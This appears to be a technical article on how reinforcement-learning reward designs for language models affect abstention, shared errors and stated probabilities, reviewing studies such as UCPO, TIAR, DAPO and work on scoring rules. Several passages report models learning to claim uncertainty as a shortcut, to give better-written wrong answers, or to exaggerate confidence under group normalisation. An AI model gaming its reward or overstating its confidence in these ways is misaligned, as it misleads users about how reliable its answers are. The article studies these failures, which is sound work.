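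Real models can usually tell some hard questions from easy ones, so the effect should be weaker than in these examples. But training on one kind of question does change behaviour on others. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models to judge whether Python functions were correct. A verdict of "correct" earned a fixed reward without any check, while a verdict of "buggy" earned a reward only with an input that exposed the bug. When reporting a bug in a faulty function initially earned three times as much on average as calling the function correct, the trained models judged only 45% and 52% of the correct functions to be correct. No bug report on a correct function could earn anything, so the habit of reporting bugs must have spread from the faulty functions. These runs used mean-centring, so habits can spread without the division.

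### Fixed abstention rewards on easy and hard tasks

In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report both too little abstention and too much. They trained the open models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using standard GRPO with groups of eight replies. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0, and a reply of "uncertain" a fixed reward of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Since errors earned 0, the fixed reward was also the intended confidence threshold for answering.

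One set of runs used mathematics problems and another used multiple-choice questions on general subjects. In the next table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of attempted questions that the model got right. The second is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of that percentage and the percentage of all questions that the model got right. The F1 score falls when a model abstains on questions it could have answered correctly.

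| Training | Qwen, mathematics | Llama, mathematics | Qwen, general | Llama, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no reward for abstaining | 75.6 / 75.1 | 20.1 / 20.1 | 73.5 / 73.0 | 49.3 / 49.3 |
| Abstention earns 0.2 | 77.7 / 75.8 | 18.0 / 13.3 | 74.2 / 73.3 | 51.0 / 51.0 |
| Abstention earns 0.5 | 76.7 / 74.8 | 24.9 / 9.0 | 77.0 / 72.6 | 56.6 / 45.3 |
| Abstention earns 0.8 | 76.4 / 75.5 | 22.1 / 4.3 | 76.3 / 73.8 | 55.7 / 44.7 |
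| UCPO | 79.6 / 75.9 | 28.5 / 22.7 | 79.7 / 70.8 | 58.6 / 43.1 |

Qwen was already good at mathematics, and its abstention rate stayed near zero during mathematics training under all three fixed rewards. Llama got only 19% of the mathematics test questions right before training. With a fixed reward of 0.5 or 0.8, its abstention rate during training rose to 100%. It still answered some of the test questions, but it abstained on many that it had been able to solve. On MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, the reward of 0.5 reduced the share Llama got right from 46% to 16%.

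Zeng and colleagues attribute both failures to the group comparison. On easy questions, they argue, correct answers raise the group's average above the reward for abstaining, so training penalizes the model for admitting doubt. On hard questions, only abstentions score well, so the model learns to claim uncertainty as a shortcut instead of trying to reason.

They add that the second process reinforces itself. When a group contains no right answers, the total push towards abstaining is proportional to √(u(1 − u)), where u is the share of replies that abstain, so the push grows until half of the replies abstain. The size of the gap between rewards does not matter in a group with only two different rewards, so the push is the same whether abstaining earns 0.2 or 0.8. Lowering the abstention reward therefore has no effect on questions that the model never gets right.

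### When training should discourage abstention

A negative advantage for abstaining is correct when the model is likely to be right, although the diagnosis treats it as a fault. Zeng and colleagues' formula implies that an abstention's advantage is negative exactly when the share of right answers, not counting abstentions, is above the abstention reward. The group comparison therefore discourages abstaining only when the reward is meant to favor answering. Suppose abstaining earns 0.8 and one reply in a group of eight abstains. If six of the others are right and one is wrong, 86% of the answers are right and the abstention gets a negative advantage. If five are right and two are wrong, the share falls to 71% and the advantage is positive.

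Much of Qwen's confidence was also justified. It answered about 96% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, so it had little reason to abstain on them. With an abstention reward of 0.2, the trainer intends the model to answer whenever it has at least a one-in-five chance of being right, so it should abstain very rarely.

But Qwen also failed to abstain where it should have. On Minerva, a set of harder science and mathematics questions, the two scores for the run with a reward of 0.8 imply that it abstained on only about 3% of questions, yet fewer than half of its answers were right. The reward therefore did not ensure the 80% confidence a trainer might have wanted.

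A correct negative advantage on easy questions can explain this only if it also affects harder ones. The two-question mixture suggests that if the model does not distinguish its weak questions well enough, updates from the easy majority can suppress abstention on those too. The division gives the easiest questions extra weight. A simpler possibility is that a model that almost never abstains produces few groups containing an abstention, and it can learn when to abstain only from those groups. Zeng and colleagues did not try their fixed rewards without the division, so their runs do not separate these causes.

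Likewise, it is honest for Llama to abstain on a question it always gets wrong, and misleading to call that reward hacking. The failure was that Llama also began abstaining on problems it could solve.

### What UCPO changes and what it costs

UCPO (Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization) separates the comparison into two parts. It first compares answers only with other answers, subtracting their average reward and dividing by their standard deviation. Each abstention then gets the advantage of a right answer multiplied by a factor

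γ = [W/(U + W)] × (1 − U) − [R/(R + W)] × U,

where R, W and U are the shares of right, wrong and uncertain replies in the group. The first term encourages abstention when errors outnumber abstentions. The second discourages it when the model abstains often on a question that it can answer. UCPO discards groups that don't contain both a right and a wrong answer.

In a group with six right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, γ is 0.33 and the abstention's advantage is +0.13. Under standard GRPO, that advantage would be negative for any abstention reward below 6/7. When abstentions are very rare, γ is close to 1, so an abstention gets nearly the same credit as a right answer, even on an easy question.

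γ falls as abstentions become more common, and the abstention rate settles where γ reaches zero. In very large groups, the formula implies that a model would abstain about 17% of the time on a question where 95% of its answers are right, 49% of the time where 40% are right, and 72% of the time where 10% are right. For groups of eight, Zeng and colleagues also average γ with the rest of the batch and stretch its range. The formula keeps the abstention rate from reaching 0% or 100%, but it replaces the threshold with a gradual rise in abstention as accuracy falls. A model that settled at these rates would still guess more than a quarter of the time when it had a 10% chance of being right. The trainer can adjust the weight of the second term, but can't set the penalty for an error.

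UCPO had the highest accuracy on answered questions in all four columns of the table. For mathematics, it also had the highest F1 scores among the trained models. On the general tasks, its F1 scores were lower than those of ordinary GRPO, at 70.8 versus 73.0 for Qwen and 43.1 versus 49.3 for Llama. Zeng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to multiple-choice tests giving credit for lucky guesses, which UCPO turns into abstentions. To test this, they gave the version of Qwen trained with ordinary GRPO the questions on which the UCPO version had abstained. It got 46% of them right, compared with 73% of all the questions.

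The questions were therefore harder than average, but 46% is well above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Whether abstaining was the better choice depends on how heavily errors are penalized. On MMLU-Redux2, the larger of the two general tests, Llama got 60% right and 14% wrong after UCPO, and 71% right and 29% wrong after ordinary GRPO. If a correct answer scores 1 and an abstention 0, UCPO scores higher than GRPO when the penalty for an error is above about 0.75. The version trained with a fixed abstention reward of 0.5 got 65% right and 17.5% wrong, and UCPO beats it only when the penalty is above about 1.5. F1 assumes one particular trade-off between errors and abstentions, so a trainer who has a penalty in mind should use that penalty to score the models.

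Both parts of the method seem necessary. Without the adjustable factor, Llama abstained on about 80% of questions in both subjects. Without the separate comparison of answers, it abstained on 12% of general questions instead of 47%. UCPO also helped with questions that have no correct answer, such as medical cases with missing information. On five sets of these from AbstentionBench, which tests when models decline to answer, a model trained with UCPO recognised an average of 61% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 40% with a fixed reward of 0.5 and zero with ordinary GRPO.

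### Tying the abstention reward to difficulty

TIAR (Trajectory-Informed Advantage Reweighting) changes the advantage of abstentions in the opposite direction on easy questions. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, start from a penalty of 1, so the intended threshold is one half. For each group, they estimate the success rate as the share of right answers among the replies that answered, p, and calculate

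1 − 2p.

This is the loss an abstention avoids minus the gain it gives up. It ranges from +1 when every answer is wrong to −1 when every answer is right.

They first used this number as the reward for abstaining, which also changed the advantages of the other replies. In the earlier group of one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions, raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.67 increases the average and spread of the group's rewards, so the right answer's advantage falls from +2.12 to +1.54. On their tests, this version averaged 66.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for the same training with a fixed abstention reward of 0, and its F1 for abstention was only 0.15 points higher.

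TIAR instead adds the number to each abstention's advantage after the division. In the example, an abstention's advantage rises from +0.71 to +1.37, and the advantages of the answers don't change. Yao and colleagues use the same logic to argue for adding a drift penalty after computing the advantages. TIAR's method protects the advantages of rare right answers from dilution, although some of these answers may be lucky guesses.

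With a penalty of 1 and a fixed abstention reward, GRPO already gives an abstention a positive advantage when fewer than half of the answers in its group are right, and a negative one when more than half are. Pan and colleagues are therefore not quite right to justify the adjustment by arguing that a fixed reward treats all questions as equally difficult. The adjustment always has the same sign as the existing advantage, so it strengthens the incentive without moving the threshold from one half. In a group with seven right answers and one abstention, it changes the abstention's advantage from −2.65 to −3.65. This could help if the original incentive was too weak, but it would not help a trainer who wants a threshold of 0.75.

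The measured gains are small. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B for 20 steps on 656 factual questions and tested them on AbstentionBench. With Llama, TIAR had a higher F1 for abstention than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would still score higher on at least 17 datasets about a third of the time. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 72.6% with TIAR and 72.7% without it.

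Each result also comes from a single training run. Another language model graded the replies, and in an earlier check it agreed with human judges 82% of the time. The effect of the adjustment varied erratically with its strength. On FreshQA, a test of facts that change over time, accuracy was 54% with no adjustment, 37% at a strength of 0.3, 56% at 0.5 and 55% at full strength. A useful adjustment should not do so much more harm when it is weak than when it is strong, so chance differences between runs may be larger than the gains that Pan and colleagues report.

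## Checking for mistakes that the whole group shares

Subtracting a group's average reward removes the effect of the question's difficulty. In tournament theory, this difficulty is a common shock, which a comparison should cancel. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The right-or-wrong scores of two answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.40. If the luck specific to each answer has a variance of 1, the shared difficulty has a variance of 0.67. Subtracting the average of seven other answers therefore reduces the noise, from a variance of 1.67 to 1.14.

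Subtracting the group average also removes the penalty for a mistake that every answer shares. If all eight answers in a group confidently give the same wrong date for a battle, each receives a reward of −λ. The average is then also −λ, so every advantage is zero, whether λ is 1 or 100. An employer can reasonably ignore a bad year that hurt all the salespeople, because it was not their fault, but a trainer wants to correct a false belief in the model.

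A model's false belief persists from one group of answers to the next. Bay and Yearick compared five sampling sessions and found that a problem's success rate hardly changed between them. Answers to one question therefore behave like independent draws from a fixed distribution. If one wrong answer has nearly all the probability, the next group will probably repeat it.

In the contests that Nieken and Sliwka studied, correlated gambles changed how much risk people took. In training, when every answer in the group is a wrong guess, the update does not discourage guessing. PPO's value model does not solve this, because once it has learned to predict the reward, it also predicts −λ for these guesses.

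### Waiting for an abstention

On a question the model always gets wrong, only an abstention can earn a higher reward than a wrong answer. In a group of eight responses, GRPO gives a lone abstention an advantage of +2.65 if wrong answers carry any penalty, but zero if responses are graded only as right or wrong.

The next table gives the chance that a group contains at least one abstention.

| Abstention rate | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
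|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

If the model abstains 1% of the time, about one in 13 groups of eight responses contains an abstention. If that rate stays the same while the trainer goes through the questions ten times, 45% of the questions will never produce an abstention. At a rate of 0.1%, 92% of them never will.

With mean-centring, the average update is still correct, but it comes from only a few groups. At λ = 1 and an abstention rate of 1%, 92% of groups leave the answer rate unchanged, and nearly all the others push towards abstaining with a strength of 0.875. Meanwhile, updates from easier questions can make abstentions even rarer. Pan and colleagues' bonus for abstaining has no effect in groups without an abstention.

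*Mem-π* (2026) offers some evidence that the starting abstention rate matters. It trains a model to decide when to give an agent remembered experience and when to abstain. When the model abstained about half the time at the start, its abstention rate settled within about 100 training steps. When the rate started near zero, it rose slowly to about 21% and never reached the other run's level. The model decides whether a memory would help, not whether an answer is true, but the shortage of early abstentions is the same.

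### What dynamic sampling discards

*DAPO* (2025) replaces groups in which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. These groups don't affect the model, and they become more common during training as the model answers more questions correctly on every attempt. Fewer groups in each batch then contribute to the updates, which become noisier. DAPO's method, called dynamic sampling, samples 16 answers per question and keeps drawing questions, discarding the unanimous ones, until the batch contains 512 usable questions. Adding this to DAPO's other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

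Discarding a group whose replies all earn the same reward loses nothing. But DAPO's published rule keeps a group only if at least one reply is right and at least one is not. When errors carry a penalty, the rule therefore discards a group made up of wrong answers and abstentions, even though its rewards are unequal.

| Group of eight | Standard GRPO advantage of the odd reply | Rule based on right answers | Rule based on unequal rewards |
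|---|---|---|---|
| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | Abstention: +2.65 | Discards | Keeps |
| 7 abstentions, 1 wrong | Wrong answer: −2.65 | Discards | Keeps |
| 7 right, 1 abstention | Abstention: −2.65 | Keeps | Keeps |
| 7 abstentions, 1 right | Right answer: +2.65 | Keeps | Keeps |

Counting right answers discards the two groups that would train the model to abstain and keeps the two that train it to answer. For groups with one abstention on a question with a success rate of 0.1, and a penalty of 1, the rule removes about three quarters of the training signal towards abstaining that they would provide under standard GRPO. The effect is stronger when abstentions are common. If a group contains one guess and the rest are abstentions, the guess affects training only if it is right, so training favours guessing at any success rate above zero.

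DAPO gives every reply that is not right a reward of −1, so its designers had no reason to consider this problem, which arises when a trainer adds a separate reward for abstaining and leaves the filter unchanged. Training software differs in how it filters groups. The example configuration in nano-verl's *Recipe* filters on accuracy and lists reward-based measures as alternatives. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes a filter that keeps groups with a nonzero standard deviation, which should keep all four groups in the table. A trainer can check which groups a filter keeps by running those four through the code.

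Either filter discards a group of eight wrong answers. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO, with its fixed group size, mostly discards the hardest questions and concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. It instead samples more answers to hard questions. In the data on 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick found that 4.0% had no right answer in 64 attempts. If the model would never solve these problems even with more attempts, it can't learn anything about them from right-or-wrong grading, whatever the group size. With a penalty for errors, a larger group could still help if it included an abstention.

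The filter also affects which errors training corrects. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on hard questions, dynamic sampling amplifies the average advantage of wrong answers more than that of right answers. At a success rate of 0.05, only 30% of wrong answers in groups of eight have a right answer beside them. Averaging over only those groups multiplies a wrong answer's average advantage by 3.3 and hardly changes a right answer's. Positive and negative advantages still balance within each group. With right-or-wrong rewards, training penalises a wrong answer only when another sample in its group was right, so it doesn't correct errors that the model makes every time.

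Another option is to look for more varied answers before dropping a question. *Omni-Persona* (2026) resamples a unanimous group up to twice, raising the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is) from 1.1 to at most 1.6. This makes a rare abstention more likely to appear, but the new answers come from a more random version of the model than the one users will get.

### How often samples repeat an error

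*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses 50 samples per question that graduate students collected from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models. One test was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed on an answer, and 48% of those answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tested it.

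If 80% of samples are wrong, a group of eight usually still includes a correct one, because all eight are wrong only 17% of the time. If 99% are wrong, all eight are wrong 92% of the time.

Some of the agreement also came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, gpt-4.1's most common answer had the same content as before on only 56% of them. A few of the questions also seem to have a wrong or ambiguous answer key. On AIME problems, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, wrong answers often differed from one another. In Ding's smaller test of newer Claude models, with ten samples per question, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the 48 GPQA questions and was wrong on 36% of those.

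Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used a stricter test, counting an error as self-consistent only if 15 random samples and the model's single most likely answer all had the same wrong meaning. They tested Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

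These errors are also harder for a model to detect and abstain on. Disagreement between samples is a common sign that a model's answer may be wrong, but self-consistent errors do not produce it. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, a measure of this disagreement distinguished right answers from inconsistent errors with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For self-consistent errors, the score was 0.46. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.79 on these errors, so the activations contain some information that the model could use to abstain.

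Training with GRPO may make some errors more confident. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) reports that, after a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model was trained, a substantial share of its wrong answers were much more probable than under the reference model. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO does not penalise confident errors more than tentative ones.

### When the reward shares the mistake

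The danger is greater when the reward comes from the model's own answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, the trainer has no answer key, so it treats the most common answer in the group as correct and gives every matching answer a reward of 1.

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 samples share a wrong answer, 10 are right and 4 give other wrong answers. The 18 samples with the most common answer earn 1 and the rest earn 0. Under GRPO's formula, each of the 18 then gets an advantage of +0.88, and each right answer gets −1.13. An abstention in place of one of the other four would also get −1.13. The shared wrong answer becomes more common in the next group. Once it has all 32 votes, every advantage is zero, so the error stays.

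In an audit of one training run on mathematics problems, 82% of the reward errors in the final stage were rewards for wrong answers. Overall reward accuracy was still about 94%, partly because wrong answers outside the largest cluster correctly earned 0. High reward accuracy can therefore hide rewards for wrong answers, which are the errors that matter most here.

TRUER corrects these rewards with a second model trained on separate questions with known answers, emphasising cases where the majority is wrong or a minority is right. The second model accepts or rejects the most common answer. If it rejects that answer, it considers the second most common, and if it accepts neither, all the rewards are zero. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, the correction raised reward accuracy from 61% to 88% and the share of right answers from 20.2% to 24.8%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that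 the model being trained can remain wrong when the second model repeatedly accepts neither answer.

A language model used as a grader may share a false belief with the model in training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same developer agreed more than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

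Tan and colleagues seem to find the opposite. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But they included questions that Llama got right, whereas the other two studies looked only at questions that the models being compared got wrong. A grader from another developer can therefore catch many repeated errors, although its agreement does not prove that an answer is right.

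Graded scores cause a different problem, because they can differ even when every answer in the group is wrong. Suppose a judge gives seven wrong answers −1 and an eighth wrong answer −0.9 because it is better written. Standard GRPO then gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65, which trains the model to produce better-written wrong answers. *CoRPO* (2025) warns that this can happen whenever a wrong answer scores above its group's average, which is common on hard questions.

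### What to measure during training

A log that reports only the share of unanimous groups combines questions the model has mastered with questions it always gets wrong. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a run with groups of four in which 54.75% of groups were all wrong and 14.5% were all right. Larger groups reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with groups of 16, about 45% were all wrong early in training and 35% at the end. Recording all-wrong groups by question is useful because a question that the whole group gets wrong every time it appears is a good candidate for abstention. It may also have an error in its answer key.

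For each all-wrong group, the trainer should also record how many of the wrong answers match, because eight different wrong answers and eight identical ones both give zero advantages. Scattered answers suggest that the model is guessing and could learn to abstain when its answers vary, whereas identical answers suggest a false belief, which may need new training data or an outside check. On multiple-choice questions, some wrong answers match by chance. Shuffling the options helps show whether the model holds a false belief or habitually chooses one position.

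A check for shared mistakes should also compare the average reward of a group's answers with a baseline from outside the group. The simplest baseline is 0, the reward for abstaining. If the average is well below 0 over repeated visits to a question, the model would do better to abstain on it, even if every advantage was zero.

A trainer can use a fixed baseline in the update as well. Nie and colleagues gave every right answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of how the rest of the group scored. On school arithmetic with groups of four, a nine-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 73.8%, compared with 28.4% when the advantage was the reward minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation. With groups of eight, the gap was smaller, at 85.8% against 81.7%. The model started at 25.5%, which is low for its size on such easy problems, so some of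 the gain may have come from learning the required answer format. The experiment did not include abstention.

A fixed baseline spreads the update over more groups than mean-centring does, without changing its average direction. In the earlier example, with λ = 1 and an abstention rate of 1%, a baseline of 0 makes every all-wrong group push towards abstaining with a strength of 0.08. Mean-centring gives a push of 0.875 in about one group in 13. However, a fixed baseline adds noise on other questions because it does not adjust for difficulty. Lowering the probability of one wrong answer can also raise the probability of another.

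Feng and colleagues instead give wrong answers lower rewards when the model is more confident in them, so rewards differ even within a group where every answer is wrong. Their models solved more hard mathematics problems. But they still subtract the group's average, so the less confident wrong answers get positive advantages. This encourages the model to try other answers, which helps if it can find the right one, but does not by itself teach it to say "I don't know".

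## Training models to state probabilities

A model can give an answer and the probability that the answer is right, instead of choosing between an answer and "I don't know". Each user can then decide how much confidence is enough, so the trainer does not have to set a threshold for answering. Forecasting models also state probabilities, but about events in the world.

The trainer can observe only whether the event happened or the answer was right, not the true probability. The reward therefore has to be highest on average when the model states the probability it believes, and the advantage formula has to preserve this property.

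### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Let p be the true probability of an event and c the probability that the model states. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is −(c − y)². The logarithmic score is ln c if the event happens and ln(1 − c) if it does not. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that stating the true probability gives a higher expected score than stating any other number. For the Brier score, the expected value is

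−(c − p)² − p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on c, so the best choice is c = p.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between c and y, the expected score at p = 0.7 rises steadily with c, so the best number to state is 1.

The next table shows both proper scores for an event with a true probability of 0.7. The last column gives the chance of outscoring a rival who honestly states 0.7.

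| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Chance of beating the honest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.250 | −0.693 | 30% |
| 0.7 | −0.210 | −0.611 | Tie |
| 0.9 | −0.250 | −0.765 | 70% |
| 0.99 | −0.294 | −1.389 | 70% |

The logarithmic score is minus infinity if the model states 0 for an event that happens, so trainers usually put a floor under the probability used to compute it. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the floor makes the score slightly improper, because the model does better by stating 0 when an outcome's true probability is below the floor. With the paper's floor of 0.001, the difference is tiny.

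### Why forecasting contests reward exaggeration

A forecaster rewarded with the score itself should choose the second row of the table, while one rewarded only for beating the honest rival should choose the third or fourth. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who receive a proper score but also care about doing better than someone else. Such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1, so even well-calibrated ones can look overconfident. A decision maker who knows this can correct for it.

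*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and one who believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first gets the better score only if the event does not happen, which that forecaster believes has a 20% chance. If the first forecaster instead states a probability above 0.9, they win if the event happens, which they believe has an 80% chance. The second forecaster then has a reason to state an even higher probability.

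In 2017, the data science company Kaggle ran a contest to predict college basketball results. The winner told Kaggle that the winning entry had modelled the other contestants' likely submissions as well as the games.

Changing the scoring rule does not help, because Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic winner gives a strict incentive to be honest. With one event, a stated probability can win if the event happens, if it doesn't, in both cases or in neither. Since there are only four possibilities for infinitely many probabilities, many probabilities win in the same cases, and stating the true one can't always be strictly better than stating another.

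*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that honesty need not be a forecaster's best strategy even when a contest covers many events, contrary to a common assumption. A weaker forecaster exaggerates, because a wider spread of possible scores gives a better chance of coming first. A forecaster who is far ahead hedges towards the others' numbers to protect the lead.

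In one of their examples, a forecaster knows that each of at least 32 events has a 90% chance, while the rivals know nothing and state 50% every time. The forecaster is more likely to win by stating 70% than by stating 90%. With 32 events and the Brier score, the honest forecaster wins if at least 23 events happen, and the hedging forecaster wins if at least 20 do. Hedging raises the chance of winning only from about 99.9% to more than 99.99%, so the incentive to hedge is very small here. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they can win and are unsure enough about each other's forecasts and about the events.

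Group-normalised training compares sampled answers separately for each question, so it resembles a series of one-event contests. No answer starts with a lead to protect, so the remaining danger is exaggerated probabilities.

### Subtracting a score and dividing by one

Kilgour and Gerchak proposed a remedy in 2004, which Witkowski and colleagues describe and build on. Each forecaster receives their own score minus the average score of the others. This difference, r − m′ in the notation used earlier, equals the RLOO advantage.

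The payment rewards honesty because forecasters cannot change the others' scores by changing their own forecasts. In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster would still beat the second 80% of the time by stating 0.95. But under the Brier score, this lowers the first forecaster's expected payment by (0.95 − 0.8)², or 0.0225, compared with stating 0.8.

Witkowski and colleagues needed to award a single prize, so they turned these payments into chances in a lottery. The lottery encourages honesty, but it can favour the better forecaster only slightly. If the true probability is 0.8 and the two forecasters state 0.8 and 0.9, the one who states 0.8 wins only 50.5% of the time. They prove that, under mild conditions, no other contest that encourages honesty between two forecasters on one event favours the better one more strongly. A trainer does not need to pick a winner,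 so they can use the payments directly as advantages.

They also considered a simpler idea, dividing each forecaster's score by the total of all the scores, but this removes the incentive to be honest. In their example, the score is 1 − (c − y)², one forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 0.5, and the other always states 1.

| First forecaster states | Share of the total if the event happens | Share if it does not | Average |
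|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.75/1.75 = 0.43 | 0.75/0.75 = 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.96/1.96 = 0.49 | 0.36/0.36 = 1 | 0.74 |

If the event does not happen, the rival scores zero and the first forecaster gets the whole total, however poor the forecast was. Exaggerating therefore does not lower the first forecaster's score in that case, and it raises the score if the event happens. This incentive arises because the divisor depends on the outcome. A divisor that was the same for both outcomes would only rescale the scores.

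### One random outcome for the whole group

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores instead of the total, but this divisor can also depend on the outcome. When a model forecasts an event, the trainer samples several stated probabilities for the same question and scores them all against one outcome. Subtracting the average score removes the luck that all the samples share, but not the outcome's effect on the spread of the scores.

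With two samples, dividing by the group's standard deviation has the same effect under any proper scoring rule. If the true probability is 0.7, the higher of the two stated probabilities scores better 70% of the time. Its advantage after the division is +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, which averages +0.4 whether the stated probability is 0.71 or 0.99. If the trainer only subtracts the group mean, the advantage also depends on how extreme the stated probability is. A stated 0.99 paired with an honest 0.7 then has an average advantage of −0.04 under the Brier score and −0.39 under the logarithmic score.

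A larger group has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose four sampled forecasts are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the trainer uses the Brier score. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it does not, because the Brier score changes faster when the forecast is further from the outcome. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore magnifies the reward for overconfidence about three times as much as the penalty.

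| Stated probability | Average advantage, mean-centring | Average advantage, with the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 (honest) | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 0.9 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Bereket and Leskovec tested this in two experiments, one with synthetic data and one with the gene predictions described earlier. Both experiments used the logarithmic score.

The synthetic experiment used 10,000 questions, each assigned at random to one of 20 categories. Each category had a true probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the answer to each question was drawn using its category's probability. The "model" was a table of adjustable numbers used to choose one of 99 tokens, which stood for probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. The table could easily represent the right probability, so any error had to come from training.

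In the gene experiment, each prompt named a gene that CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, would turn down, and listed 15 marker genes that described a pattern of cell activity. Qwen3-4B stated the probability, from 1% to 99%, that turning down the gene would strongly affect that pattern. The data contained equal numbers of strong and weak effects. Bereket and Leskovec trained the model with four samples per question and tested it on genes absent from the training data.

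The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. It also gives the AUROC, which is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it did not.

| Method | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | AUROC, synthetic | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
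| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

In the synthetic experiment, the model trained with GRPO learned to state 0.99, the highest available probability, for every category with a true probability above one half, and 0.01, the lowest, for every category below it. If true probabilities are evenly spread, stating only these two values should give a calibration error of about 0.24, which matches the measured error. The model was therefore about as overconfident as its 99 probability tokens allowed. The AUROC fell because the model gave the same number to categories with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95.

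Bereket and Leskovec also tested whether the limit on update size caused GRPO's calibration error. In the synthetic experiment, they made ten updates per batch and changed the limit from 0.2 to 0.001, but the error stayed at 0.239.

The GRPO model tested in the gene experiment may be worse than one a careful team would release. The researchers tested all four methods after 15 passes through the training data. They chose that version for the other three methods because it had the best validation score. GRPO's validation score had begun to fall early in training, but they wanted to see where it would end up. A team that tracked the logarithmic score on held-out questions could have stopped sooner.

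### Why the exaggeration feeds itself

Bereket and Leskovec found almost no bias under a uniform policy, which states every probability equally often. The scores under that policy are equally spread out whether or not the event happens. The bias appears once the model starts favouring probabilities near the true one, and it grows as those probabilities become more extreme.

A short calculation shows how far this goes. In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as replacing the true probability p with a distorted target, in which each outcome's probability is divided by the spread of the scores for that outcome. Suppose the model's stated probabilities all lie close to some number c. Under any smooth proper score, the ratio of the spread if the event happens to the spread if it does not is (1 − c)/c. This follows from properness itself: if c is the true probability,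 a small change in the stated number must gain as much on average from one outcome as it loses from the other. The distorted target is then

pc / [pc + (1 − p)(1 − c)].

For a true probability of 0.7, the target moves with the model.

| Where the model's numbers lie now | Target that training rewards |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 |

When an event's true probability is above one half, the target is always higher than the probability the model currently states, so the stated probability rises past the honest value and continues towards 1. When the true probability is below one half, the stated probability moves towards 0 in the same way. At exactly one half, the target equals whatever probability the model currently states, so training does not move it towards the honest value.

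Bereket and Leskovec expected the bias to affect strictly proper scores in general but did not prove it. This calculation supports their expectation for large groups whose stated probabilities are close together. Switching from the logarithmic to the Brier score would not remove the bias.

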